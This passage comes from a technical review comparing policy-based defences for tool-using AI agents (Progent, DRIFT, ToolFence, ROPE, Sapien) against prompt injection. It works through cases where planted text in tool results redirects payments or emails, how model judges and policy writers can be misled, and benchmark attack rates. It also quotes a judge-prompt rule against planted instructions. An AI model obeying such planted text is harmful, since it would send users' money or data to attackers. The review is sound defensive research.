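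Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. To test for it, Progent translates each tool's rules into a logical formula, which is true of a call when no "forbid" rule matches and at least one "allow" rule does. The solver then searches for arguments that the new policy permits and the old one does not. Suppose the old policy allows payments of up to 100 to anyone, and the new one allows only a payment of exactly 40 to Ben. The old policy already allowed that payment, so the change is a narrowing. If the new policy instead allowed payments of up to 150 to Ben, the solver would find a payment that the old policy did not allow, such as 120, and Progent would request approval.

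The revision also removes the priority number from individual rules. Within a policy, "forbid" rules always come first, and priority now applies to whole layers of policies, such as those of an organisation, a developer and a user. The enforcer checks the highest layer first and moves to the next only if no rule in the higher layer matches. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy therefore never permits more than the generic policy does. However, their algorithm guarantees only that the generic policy's explicit prohibitions hold, because a task policy may allow any call that the generic rules do not mention. A stricter task policy also cannot withdraw a permission that a generic rule grants.

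### The limits of a policy that can only shrink

Monotonic confinement protects the user only as well as the initial policy does. In the refund task, the request names no recipient, so the first policy may allow `send_money` to anyone. A note in the transaction history could then mislead the model into writing a policy that permits payments only to the attacker's account, which would also stop the agent from paying Ben. The solver would classify this change as a narrowing, because the old policy already allowed payments to that account, and Progent would apply it without asking anyone.

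A stricter initial policy closes this gap but needs a person. If the first policy denies `send_money` altogether, adding a recipient later is an expansion, and the user sees the name before approving it. The approver module, which handles such requests, has several settings. Shi and colleagues compared four of them on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o in both roles:

| Setting | Narrowing updates | Expanding updates | Attack success rate |
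|---|---|---|---|
| Updates off | None | None | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Applied | Denied | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | Applied | A person decides | 0% |

Without any defence the rate was 39.9%. Only 6% of updates expanded the agent's permissions, so human review would not interrupt the user often. However, the reviewer in this test also checked the initial policy, never granted unrestricted use of a tool like `send_money` and always rejected a malicious address. Real users may approve requests without reading them, and even a careful user has little information for judging an unfamiliar account number. Automatic denial doesn't rely on the user's judgement, but it blocks tasks like the one with the blog link, where the agent needs a permission that the request did not suggest.

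The revised paper's main results, including its headline figure of 1.0%, use automatic approval to represent a careless user, so the new check blocks nothing in that setting.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 2.2% from 2025 either, because the revision drops two attacker goals from the travel tasks, both to make the agent choose one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues reason that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person as well, and that no permission rule can prevent a booking the task allows. Each goal was tested on 20 travel tasks, so dropping both removes 40 of the 629 cases. Of the 14 attacks that succeeded against Progent in 2025, eight were in travel. If all eight pursued the excluded goals, 6 of the remaining 589 attacks would have succeeded against the old system, which is also 1.0%. The changed test may therefore explain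 more of the apparent improvement than the new design does.

Progent now reduces attack success on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%, compared with 7.3% in 2025. Malicious tools that resemble legitimate ones still cause most of the failures, but the revised threat model no longer lists an attacker who adds tools to the agent's toolkit.

Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to existing software, including the LangChain and OpenAI agent frameworks and the coding agent OpenHands. They report attack success of around 1% on a version of AgentDojo adapted for these systems. Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. Users can instead route an agent's traffic through a Progent proxy without changing the agent, but built-in tools that bypass MCP also bypass the proxy, so the policy does not apply to them.

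### Permissions that no attack happened to use

A benchmark tries only a few attacks per task, so an attack success rate of 1% does not show that a policy is close to least privilege. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, directly measure the permissions that remain under five defences, including Progent. For each AgentDojo task, they construct calls that the task does not need and check whether the defence would allow them. They repeat the attacker's calls at every stage of the task to detect policies that become looser as the agent proceeds.

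Their main measure, over-privilege leakage, is the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by the harm each could do:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered).

The weights run from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. In one banking task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and updates the rent payment. Checking the account balance is unnecessary for this task and has a weight of 1, while sending money to a stranger has a weight of 27. Progent's human-written rules for AgentDojo allow common read-only tools in every task, so they would probably permit the balance check. That kind of leakage has a low weight, but it could matter for an agent with access to medical records or private messages, where reading itself does the harm.

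Sharma and colleagues found that neither utility nor attack success predicts leakage. Two of the five defences differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. The result also changed with the model that made the decisions, and when they asked the same questions again. A developer who has a model write Progent policies would therefore need to test several policies for the same request, since the next policy may be less tight than the last.

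## DRIFT and ToolFence, checks on planned steps and argument values

Progent has a model rewrite a whole policy mid-task, which is difficult for a small model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *DRIFT* that Progent's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.2% with GPT-4o and 9.4% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Their system, DRIFT, splits the work into simpler parts. A model writes down the expected steps before the agent starts. If the agent later departs from them, a model only has to identify the kind of tool involved and judge whether the change still serves the request. DRIFT's attack success rate stayed below 2% with both models.

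### A plan and a checklist

DRIFT's policy generator reads the user's request and the tool documentation, but no tool results. It breaks the task into subtasks and writes the shortest sequence of functions that would complete them. It also writes a checklist of the arguments each function needs and the earlier functions those arguments depend on. The checklist is in the same JSON Schema format that Progent uses.

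The checklist can catch attacks that the sequence misses. Suppose a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, and an attacker plants text instructing the agent to book one from London to New York. Both bookings use the same function at the same point in the plan, but the attacker's cities differ from those on the checklist.

This works because the request names the cities. An invented plan for two versions of the refund shows what happens when a request says less:

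| Function | "Refund Ben Okafor 40 pounds" | "Refund the person who sent me money last week" |
|---|---|---|
| `list_transactions` | Not needed | First step, no constraint |
| `send_money` | The recipient is Ben Okafor and the amount is 40 | The recipient and amount depend on `list_transactions` |

For the second request, the generator can record where the recipient should come from but not who it is.

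### When the agent departs from the plan

Before each call runs, DRIFT adds its function to the sequence of calls so far and compares the result with the plan. A call that comes next in the plan and matches the checklist can run. For a function outside the plan, the outcome depends on its privilege class, which a model assigns from the tool's description:

- Read functions, such as `get_inbox`, only retrieve data. DRIFT lets them run.
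- Write functions, such as `update_user_info`, create, change or delete data. DRIFT refers them to a model judge.
- Execute functions, such as `send_email`, interact with third parties. DRIFT refers these to the judge too.

The judge receives the user's request, the original plan and the new sequence, and determines whether the agent is still working towards the user's task. If so, DRIFT adds the function to the plan and the checklist; otherwise, it requests the user's approval. The experiments had no user to give approval, so a "no" from the judge counted as a denial.

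*MetaPI* (2026), a project that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests, describes in more detail how DRIFT runs. The judge sees neither the arguments of the proposed call nor any tool result, so planted text cannot reach it directly, but it also cannot tell whether an email is going to a colleague or a stranger. An attacker who leads the agent to a plausible function has a good chance of getting the judge's approval, and only the checklist can then block the call. DRIFT also blocks exact repeats of earlier calls, which would stop the agent paying Ben the same 40 pounds twice.

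Allowing all reads keeps many legitimate tasks from failing, since agents often need to look up something the request did not mention. Li and colleagues argue that reading poses no direct risk to the user, but this is not true of some tools. A request for a web page, for example, can send private data to a stranger in the URL.

### Removing planted text from memory

Denying a call leaves the planted text in the agent's context, so the agent reads it again at every later step. Some planted text also does harm without changing any tool call, for instance by making the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. DRIFT therefore includes an injection isolator, a separate model that reads each tool result alongside the user's request and lists any instructions in the result that conflict with the request. Ordinary code then masks those instructions before the result enters the agent's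 memory.

The isolator is the part of DRIFT that depends on a model reading untrusted text. It cannot call tools or communicate with the agent, so an attacker who fools it can keep the planted text in place but cannot directly trigger an action. According to *MetaPI*, the isolator also fails open, so the agent receives the result unchanged when the isolator cannot name the passages to delete.

Li and colleagues tested planted text that targeted the isolator itself. The overall attack success rate rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%, but in banking it rose from 4.9% to 7.6%. Attacks improved by an automated method succeeded slightly less often, at 2.0% overall.

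### What each component of DRIFT contributes

To separate the effects of the components, Li and colleagues added them to a GPT-4o mini agent one at a time and ran AgentDojo:

| Components | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan, checklist and approval of departures | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
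| All of these and the isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but lowered utility by 20 percentage points. It failed mostly on tasks that needed three or more calls, where a plan written in advance is more likely to miss a step. Approving departures from the plan restored most of the lost utility but allowed some attacks to succeed again, and the isolator then reduced their number. The isolator alone, with no policy, prevented about 70% of successful attacks and lowered utility by two points. Much of DRIFT's security therefore comes from filtering text, which depends on how well a model recognises the attack.

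DRIFT had similar results with stronger models of the time, reducing attack success from 51.7% to 1.7% with GPT-4o and from 37.1% to 1.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 2.4 million tokens on the benchmark's tasks, almost three times as many as the unprotected agent but slightly fewer than Progent.

These percentages are plain averages of the four AgentDojo settings, so they hide that the remaining successful attacks are concentrated in banking, where 7 of 144 succeeded with GPT-4o mini. The percentages reported for the office tasks fit 240 attack cases for the unprotected agent but 560 for DRIFT, which suggests that the two ran on different versions of the benchmark. A version difference would not explain such a large fall in attack success, but it could explain the small gain in utility under attack.

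### Hijacking within an allowed tool

An attacker can sometimes exploit a tool that the user's task requires. In the refund task, the agent has to call `send_money`. If planted text leads it to pay the attacker instead of Ben, the call still uses a permitted tool, at the expected step, for the purpose the user stated, so a tool allowlist would approve it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

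They measured how common it is on AgentDojo by comparing the calls each user task requires with those each attacker goal requires:

| Setting | Attack needs another tool | Attack uses only the task's tools | No comparable tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 222 | 18 | 0 |
| Slack | 86 | 19 | 0 |
| Travel | 114 | 6 | 20 |
| Banking | 102 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 524 | 85 | 20 |

A perfect tool allowlist could stop 83% of AgentDojo's attacks without checking any arguments, so a low average attack success rate on this benchmark is weak evidence that a defense would catch a changed recipient. Within-tool attacks are most common in banking, at 29% of attacks, and DRIFT also had the most trouble there.

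*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested DRIFT and Progent on attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it with another. The two defences blocked at most 9.7% of the attacked calls that agents proposed. Every block came from a rule on arguments, and none came from DRIFT's plan comparison, its model judge or Progent's allowlist. With GLM-5 as the agent, the full version of DRIFT blocked none of 26 attacked calls, and 24 took effect. The isolator did better, completely removing the planted text from 53% to 60% of the items it examined.

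Progent and DRIFT can both express a rule on the recipient. But when the agent has to look up the recipient, the rule must also specify which source may supply the value.

### How ToolFence ties arguments to sources

ToolFence's policy generator is a model that reads the user's request and a list of developer-reviewed tool definitions. The agent may also see descriptions from outside servers, but the generator does not, so a malicious description cannot influence the policy the way it can with Progent.

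The generator writes a set of capabilities. Each one permits a tool for a limited number of uses and gives every argument one of three rules:

- A fixed argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must match a value that a named tool returned during the current session, and the rule can specify the field.
- A free argument can take any value, which suits arguments that cannot redirect the action.

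For the vague refund request, an invented capability could read

*γ* = (`send_money`, recipient ↦ sender field of `list_transactions`, amount ↦ amount field of `list_transactions`, *κ* = 1),

where *κ* is the number of uses left. If the request had named Ben and the amount, both arguments would be fixed instead. Sapien, the system in the next section, also writes rules about values that earlier calls returned.

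Code checks part of the generator's work. For any action that changes something, the generator has to quote the words in the request that justify it, and the code confirms that the request contains them. The code also takes each tool's effect, such as "financial" or "delete", from the reviewed list and ignores any label the generator supplies. These checks catch invented evidence, but they can still miss a wrong reading of a genuine sentence.

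At run time, the policy enforcer is code too. It allows a call *a* under a capability *γ* only if

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (*κ* > 0).

A tool call is allowed when the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match, every argument satisfies its rule, and at least one use remains. Li, Cao and Xiao formalise these conditions as a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Permissions and tool results occupy separate places, and no rule turns a result into a permission. A completed payment uses up its token, so the agent can't pay twice.

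If a note in the transaction history asks the agent to send the refund to another account, the code denies the transfer because that account appears in the note but not in the sender field. A rule that accepted any value from `list_transactions` would accept the account. The stricter rule can still allow a transfer to an attacker who made a small genuine payment last week, because their account is then in the sender field and the policy alone cannot distinguish them from Ben.

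### Where ToolFence brings in a model judge

ToolFence's generator may miss a step, as DRIFT's does. When no capability covers a call, ToolFence asks a separate model judge whether to create one. The judge sees the request, the tool's reviewed description and effect, and the kind of source each argument would need, such as "copied from `list_transactions`", but not the actual values. If the judge approves, the agent must propose the call again, and the code checks its values as usual.

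ToolFence stores approved capabilities without their values and can reuse them in later sessions. Reusing them halved the number of judge calls in the experiments, but it could carry a mistaken approval from one user's task into another.

ToolFence also has a prompt for judging an individual call, and here the judge does read untrusted text. Its input includes the call's actual arguments and can include up to 400 characters of source text for each value, which an attacker may have written. The prompt instructs the judge that instructions in such text never authorise a new recipient, and that it should deny any call with side effects when unsure. The judge is still exposed to planted text, as Progent's policy writer is.

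### What ToolFence stopped, and at what cost

Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence with four agent models, using GPT-4.1 mini for the policies and the judge. They averaged AgentDojo's results over six styles of attack. The other benchmarks covered malicious tool descriptions (MCPTox), a mixture of planted tool results and poisoned memory (Agent Security Bench), and attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB). With Qwen3-max as the agent, they report:

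| Benchmark | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with ToolFence | Utility without a defence | Utility with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The utility columns cover tasks without attacks. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate with ToolFence was 0.0% for all four agents, and it was near zero on within-tool attacks alone. CaMeL also reached zero there, but its utility with Qwen3-max was only 43.1%.

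The comparison covers eleven other defences but leaves out DRIFT and Progent, the two closest in design. Also, all 108 percentages reported for Qwen3-max on the three benchmarks other than AgentDojo end in a digit from 1 to 5, whereas the last digits of measured percentages are normally spread about evenly from 0 to 9. This is very unlikely to be chance, so the results need an independent run of the published code before anyone relies on their exact size.

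In a test on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, removing ToolFence's argument rules raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the judge's ability to grant new capabilities barely changed security but lowered utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the unprotected agent's 40.1%. Li, Cao and Xiao also tried having a model judge every call instead of using fixed rules. This let through 7.0% of attacks and took 3.6 times as long as running with no defence, compared with 1.8 times for ToolFence.

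Another test measured how many unauthorised calls different capabilities would accept. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, capabilities that checked only the tool's name accepted 89% of these calls. Adding a check on the source of the arguments reduced this to 85%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and adding a limit on uses reduced it to 6%. The source check looks weak here partly because the researchers had added many calls that were wrong only in their timing or repetition. All the remaining errors came from one task in which, according to the researchers, the request itself gave the attacker's bank account as that of a new landlord, which no check on the source of a value can catch.

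ToolFence is relatively fast because code handles every call that the policy already covers. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, it raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, compared with 81.7 seconds for CaMeL. Reported token use stayed close to that of the unprotected agent, but this figure excludes the tokens used by the policy generator and the judge.

Attack success was highest on AgentLAB, between 20.1% and 38.3% depending on the agent. In these attacks, text planted in several records can make a harmful step look necessary for the task. The judge may then approve a capability that is too broad, and the code will enforce it as approved.

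### ROPE, a policy based on where values come from

*ROPE* (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement; Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also restricts arguments by source, but does not use a model judge at run time. It builds on the records many platforms already keep of who supplied a piece of data. For example, an email service can verify a sender's address, and a bank records which account made a payment. An attacker can claim any identity in a message but cannot change these records.

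For each set of tools, a model lists the arguments that could cause harm and gives each a default rule, which people review once. When a request arrives, another model, the router, reads it together with this list and trusted facts such as the user's contacts. The router identifies any sources the user named and adjusts the rules for the task. It never reads tool results, and the rules then stay fixed. They come from a short list:

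| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| PROMPT | Those in the request or the user's own identity |
| SOURCED | The same, plus those from a verified source that the request names |
| RECORD | Those in the request, the user's identity or protected fields of the user's own records |
| CONST and ONEOF | One value, or a set of values, that the router takes from trusted input |
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router fixes a target named in the request |
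| DEST | File paths outside password and system folders |
| FREE | Any |

As tool results arrive, code labels each entry by its verified origin, without interpreting what it says. An ordinary file or web page counts as untrusted in full, since anyone may have written part of it. Let π(*f*, *p*) be the rule for argument *p* of tool *f*, and Adm*ₜ*(*m*) the set of values that rule *m* accepts at step *t*. A call that changes something runs only if

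*x*ₚ ∈ Adm*ₜ*(π(*f*, *p*)) for every sensitive argument *p*,

where *x*ₚ is the proposed value. The rule stays the same throughout the task, but the set it accepts can grow as the agent reads more trusted data. ROPE can therefore admit a name that the agent has only just looked up, with no plan to amend and no policy to rewrite.

In the refund task, the router could apply RECORD to the recipient. If the bank protects the sender field, Ben's account becomes acceptable, but an account in somebody's note does not. The account of an attacker who had sent money would still pass, as with ToolFence. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can steer the agent towards the wrong accepted value.

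They prove two properties for arguments whose rule is PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD. A value that appears only in text an attacker can write never passes, and rewording that text never changes the decision on a given value. Both proofs assume that the platform's labels are correct, that its records stay protected while the agent works, and that the list of sensitive arguments is complete. The first assumption is hard to meet in practice. For instance, if Alice forwards a stranger's email, the stranger's account number may arrive under Alice's verified name.

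### Tests of ROPE against DRIFT

The main tests used AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to change its plan. These are the results with GPT-4o mini, averaged over three settings:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Two of ROPE's developers, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, also worked on DRIFT, so they had little reason to run it badly. In one task that shows why DRIFT did poorly, the user asked the agent to download a document Lily had shared by email and send her a summary. DRIFT's planner had only the request, so it guessed an address for Lily and put it on the checklist. The agent later found the real address in her email, but DRIFT refused it and the summary went to the guessed address. ROPE's router named Lily as a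 source, and the code accepted the address from her message.

DRIFT also did worse against AutoDojo, an automated attacker that kept improving its planted text. Attack success on AgentDyn rose from 3.2% to 7.4% with GPT-4o mini and from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues say this happens because the judges in defences that assess the agent's behaviour have to read the attacker's text. DRIFT's judge doesn't read it, so the attacks more likely got past the isolator and then led the agent to call a function that looked reasonable to the judge. AutoDojo made almost no difference to ROPE, and AgentLAB's long attacks never succeeded against it.

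However, ROPE's low attack rate depends on a capable router. The tests that produced it used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened only two default rules across the 60 AgentDyn tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash was the router, it loosened 67 and attack success rose to 5.8%. Ignoring every change that loosens a default brought attack success to zero with each router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

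### Attacks and payments that an origin check cannot separate

Across all agents on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 ordinary attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user without making any harmful tool call. DRIFT's isolator is designed for such cases, which ROPE does not cover. In another 21, the harm was in the content of a message to a recipient the user had chosen. ROPE can check a message's address, but it has to leave the text unrestricted for the agent to write anything useful.

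The other seven involved a sensitive argument that the user had left entirely to text an attacker could write. The same situation causes most of ROPE's mistaken refusals, accounting for 83 of the 96 failed tasks without attacks in which ROPE denied a call. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to download a bill from an electricity company's website and pay it according to the instructions inside. The account number appeared only in the bill, which had no verified author, so ROPE refused the payment. If the router had made the recipient free, the payment would have gone through, but it would also have gone through if an attacker had put their own account number in the bill.

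## Sapien, policies that depend on what the agent has already done

ToolFence and ROPE restrict where the value of an argument may come from. Sapien, which researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented in October 2026, also controls the order of the agent's calls and can check each call against the results of earlier ones. For the refund, a Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient is a sender in that list and the amount also appears there. Two of Sapien's four developers, Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, had designed Conseca, whose rules cannot refer to anything the agent learns during the task.

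Tiffany and colleagues call such a policy stateful because the calls it permits depend on what the agent has already done and read. Sapien has a model write a new stateful policy for each request. Other monitors also check an agent's history, but their rules stay the same for every request. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a developer's rules to a graph of earlier messages, calls and results. *LedgerAgent* (2026) stores tool results for customer-service agents and uses them to check any call that would change something.

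### The refund as a pattern of calls

Conseca uses regular expressions to describe permitted strings of text. Sapien extends the same notation to describe permitted sequences of tool calls. An invented policy for the refund could look like this, where `last_week` is a helper function that selects incoming payments from the past seven days:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_recent_sender),
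           amount=PREDICATE(is_recent_amount))

def is_recent_sender(value):
    return any(t.sender == value for t in last_week(history.result))

def is_recent_amount(value):
    return any(t.amount == value for t in last_week(history.result))
```

The full stop between the two calls means "then", and `@history` saves the first call's arguments and result under that name. When the agent proposes a payment, the enforcer passes the recipient to `is_recent_sender`, an ordinary Python function that checks whether the recipient is among last week's senders. An account number from a note fails this test because the function doesn't check notes. The pattern contains `send_money` only once, so the agent cannot pay twice.

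This policy still has a gap because, in Sapien's published grammar, each of these test functions, called predicates, receives the value of only one argument. If Ben sent 40 pounds last week and Chloe sent 900, the policy accepts a payment of 900 to Ben, since both values appear in last week's entries. Tiffany and colleagues' description of the ideal refund policy would allow the same mismatch.

The other operators combine calls into larger patterns:

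- **Choice:** `read_inbox + read_calendar` permits one call or the other.
- **Repetition:** `search_web*` permits any number of searches, including none, while a raised plus sign in place of the asterisk requires at least one.
- **Interleaving:** `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)` permits both subtasks. The agent may mix their steps, but it must read the inbox before it sends the email and search the web before it posts the message.

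A policy can also fix an argument to a stated value, as when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme. Any argument the policy does not mention can take any value. When a saved call repeats, its variable holds a list of all the results. The agent can then read any number of emails, while a predicate ensures that it forwards only an email that it has read and that came from Acme.

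Python lets the generator write almost any test, but it also makes the policies harder to analyze. Progent's conditions are simple enough for a solver to prove that one policy permits nothing that another forbids. No solver can do that for arbitrary Python functions, so finding out what a Sapien policy permits requires searching for calls that pass.

### How the enforcer tracks the permitted steps

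Before the agent starts, Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each state marks a point in the task, and each arrow carries a tool call with its conditions. The refund policy has three states, and a short trace shows how the enforcer moves between them when Ben has sent 40 pounds:

| Proposed call | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money`, 40 to Ben | Deny: the agent has not read the history | Start |
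| `list_transactions` | Allow, and save the result as `history` | History read |
| `send_money`, 40 to an account named in a note | Deny: the account is not among last week's senders | History read |
| `send_money`, 40 to Ben | Allow | Refund paid |
| `send_money`, 40 to Ben | Deny: no arrow leaves this state | Refund paid |

Interleaved subtasks are harder to track because one call may belong to either of them. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and to answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an email search, and the policy leaves the search terms open. After the first search, the enforcer cannot tell which subtask it served, so it keeps both possibilities:

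| Call | Possibilities the enforcer keeps |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Bob" | Search 1 served the invoice, or search 1 served Bob's question |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | Search 1 served the invoice and search 2 Bob's question, or the reverse |
| 3. Forward message 9 | Search 2 served the invoice and search 1 Bob's question |
| 4. Reply to message 7 | The same, with both subtasks complete |

The third call is decisive because only search 2 returned an invoice from Acme with that number. The enforcer then checks the reply against the results of search 1.

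Each possibility is a configuration (*q*, *ρ*), where *q* is a state and *ρ* holds the saved variables. Let *C* be the set of active configurations. The enforcer allows a call to tool *a* with arguments *p* if

there is some (*q*, *ρ*) ∈ *C* with an arrow *q* → *q*′ for tool *a* whose conditions hold for *p* under *ρ*.

When the call returns, every matching configuration moves to its *q*′ and saves the result if the policy requires it. The enforcer discards the configurations that didn't match. These checks take less than a millisecond unless they involve a model.

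The agent sees the policy from the start, including the predicates and the generator's rationale. After a denial, it also learns which argument failed which test. This helps the agent plan, but it also shows a hijacked agent which harmful calls the policy would allow.

### Untrusted data in a fixed check

Sapien's enforcer reads data that an attacker may have written, which Conseca's never does. In the notation used for Conseca, the policy is π = *G*(*u*, *d*), written from the user's request and the tool documentation alone. The enforcer then computes

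*E*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, π),

where the history *h*ₜ includes every tool result so far. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is safe because the history is only an input to a fixed test. Someone who plants text in a transaction can change the values that the test examines but not the test itself. They state the underlying requirement as an informal invariant: the policy must reflect the user's intent.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent may use retrieved data to make a choice the user has already permitted, such as taking a named contact's address from a trusted directory. If a document asks the agent to copy in someone else, that requires a new permission, which must be approved by someone entitled to give it. In the refund task, the agent can use the sender field to make a permitted choice, but not an instruction in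 a note.

As with ToolFence and ROPE, an attacker who has sent the user money still passes the test. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents that run on small models, instead asks the user to confirm if the recipient appears only in a tool result. The user would therefore have to approve every refund of this kind.

The argument also assumes that tools behave as documented. Sapien's generator reads the tool documentation, so malicious descriptions are a risk, as they are for Progent.

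### Sub-policies written from a delegated page

Some requests leave the instructions to a document, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" with a link to a web page. A policy written from the request alone can permit fetching the page, but it would then have to permit almost anything. Sapien's `defer` operator leaves a hole in the policy instead, which the generator fills later:

1. The initial policy permits one call, which fetches the page, followed by a hole.
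2. The agent fetches the page, and the enforcer saves the text.
3. The agent calls a special tool named `resolve`, because no other call can take it past the hole.
4. A short function from the initial policy combines the saved text with an instruction to carry out the tasks.
5. The policy generator reads the result and writes a sub-policy, which Sapien inserts into the hole.

In the paper's example, the subtasks on the list are to forward an invoice to the accounting department and to email Alice a summary of a file. The sub-policy permits one forward and one email, both to fixed addresses, and lets the agent interleave the two subtasks.

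Step 5 puts outside data into the generator, so untrusted text can change the rule. Tiffany and colleagues defend the invariant by arguing that the user has delegated the instructions, so the page counts as if the user had typed it into the request. They also argue that an attacker who can edit somebody's to-do list doesn't need to hijack a model, because the attacker can add a task to the list.

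That is persuasive for a list that only the user can edit. It is less persuasive when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice. The user probably expects a new rent amount, but whoever wrote the notice can ask for much more. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising such changes in advance within a bounded set of actions, using a manager's task list as their example. Sapien's grammar has no such bound. The text given to the generator could state a limit, but a model would then have to respect it while reading the attacker's words. A simple addition would be a list of tools that no sub-policy may use.

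Sapien still exposes its generator to tool results less often than Progent does. Progent's policy model can read the result of any call it considers relevant, whereas Sapien's reads one only where the existing policy contains a hole. This protection fails if the generator puts a hole where the user delegated nothing. For example, a refund policy with a hole after `list_transactions` would let a stranger's transaction note influence the payment rule.

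### A model judge confined to one question

A predicate can call `verify_with_ai` to ask a model judge a yes-or-no question about a property that Python code cannot check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. If the user asks for a summary of some notes, the judge receives the notes and the proposed email, but not the rest of the agent's history. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a Google product whose judge uses the whole conversation to rule on each call.

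The notes may contain planted text, and the judge may obey it. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this can do only limited harm, because a judge can narrow what a policy permits but never widen it. Let *A*(π) be the set of calls that a policy permits at a given step, and let π₁ be the same policy with every judge replaced by the answer "yes". As long as a "yes" can only help a call to pass,

*A*(π) ⊆ *A*(π₁).

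An attacker who controls the judge can therefore gain only the permissions in π₁. In the summary example, π₁ still requires the agent to read the notes first and then send a single email to Alice, though the email could say anything.

The strength of this guarantee depends on how strict π₁ is. If a refund policy used a judge to decide whether a recipient was the right person, π₁ would allow payments to anyone. Zhou and Zhang make the related point that when a workflow asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, restricting the reply to "yes" or "no" does not give that source the right to approve it. Sapien's generator prompt instructs the model to prefer code and to use the judge only for properties that code cannot check. If the generator does not follow this instruction, the judge may still end up checking recipients and amounts.

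### Testing policies against a fully hijacked agent

An attack success rate reflects the model's own resistance as well as the effect of its permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the two by recording the calls that five small models chose after reading planted text, then replaying the same calls under different permissions. The models chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. Under broad permissions, 1,649 of these ran and the other 405 failed, so a defence should get no credit for stopping those 405. None of the 2,054 ran under permissions that Hagverdiyev had fitted to each task.

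Tiffany and colleagues leave the agent's choices out of their analytical defence rate, which assumes a full hijack. They treat only two kinds of model call as faithful:

- the call that writes the initial policy;
- a call that fills a hole from data that no attacker could have touched.

They assume that every `verify_with_ai` question gets a "yes" and that a hole filled from attacker-controlled text permits every tool.

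An attack instance pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For AgentDojo, they paired every task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting, which gave 949 instances. This includes cases where the agent would never normally read the attacker's data, which the benchmark itself leaves out. They wrote the 212 Toolathlon instances themselves. For both benchmarks, they then decided each case in up to four steps:

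1. If the policy forbids a tool that the goal requires, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the benchmark's own example of a successful attack, which only AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting as an adversary, reads the policy and looks for permitted calls that reach the goal. If it finds them, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers judge any remaining cases by hand under the same assumptions.

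The resulting figures can be too high or too low. Real judges would catch some of the attacks that the method counts as successful, while the adversary and the researchers may have missed others. The method tests policies against an attacker who can read them, so the results already account for Sapien's openness towards its agent.

### Results against a tool allowlist

The comparison system, called AllowList, has a model write a tool allowlist for each task. Four models took part, each serving as both agent and policy generator in its own runs. For reasons of cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all 108 Toolathlon tasks, and the others ran a random 20 tasks with 40 attack instances. The table gives the share of attacker goals that the policies ruled out:

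| Model | AgentDojo, AllowList | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon sample, AllowList | Toolathlon sample, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
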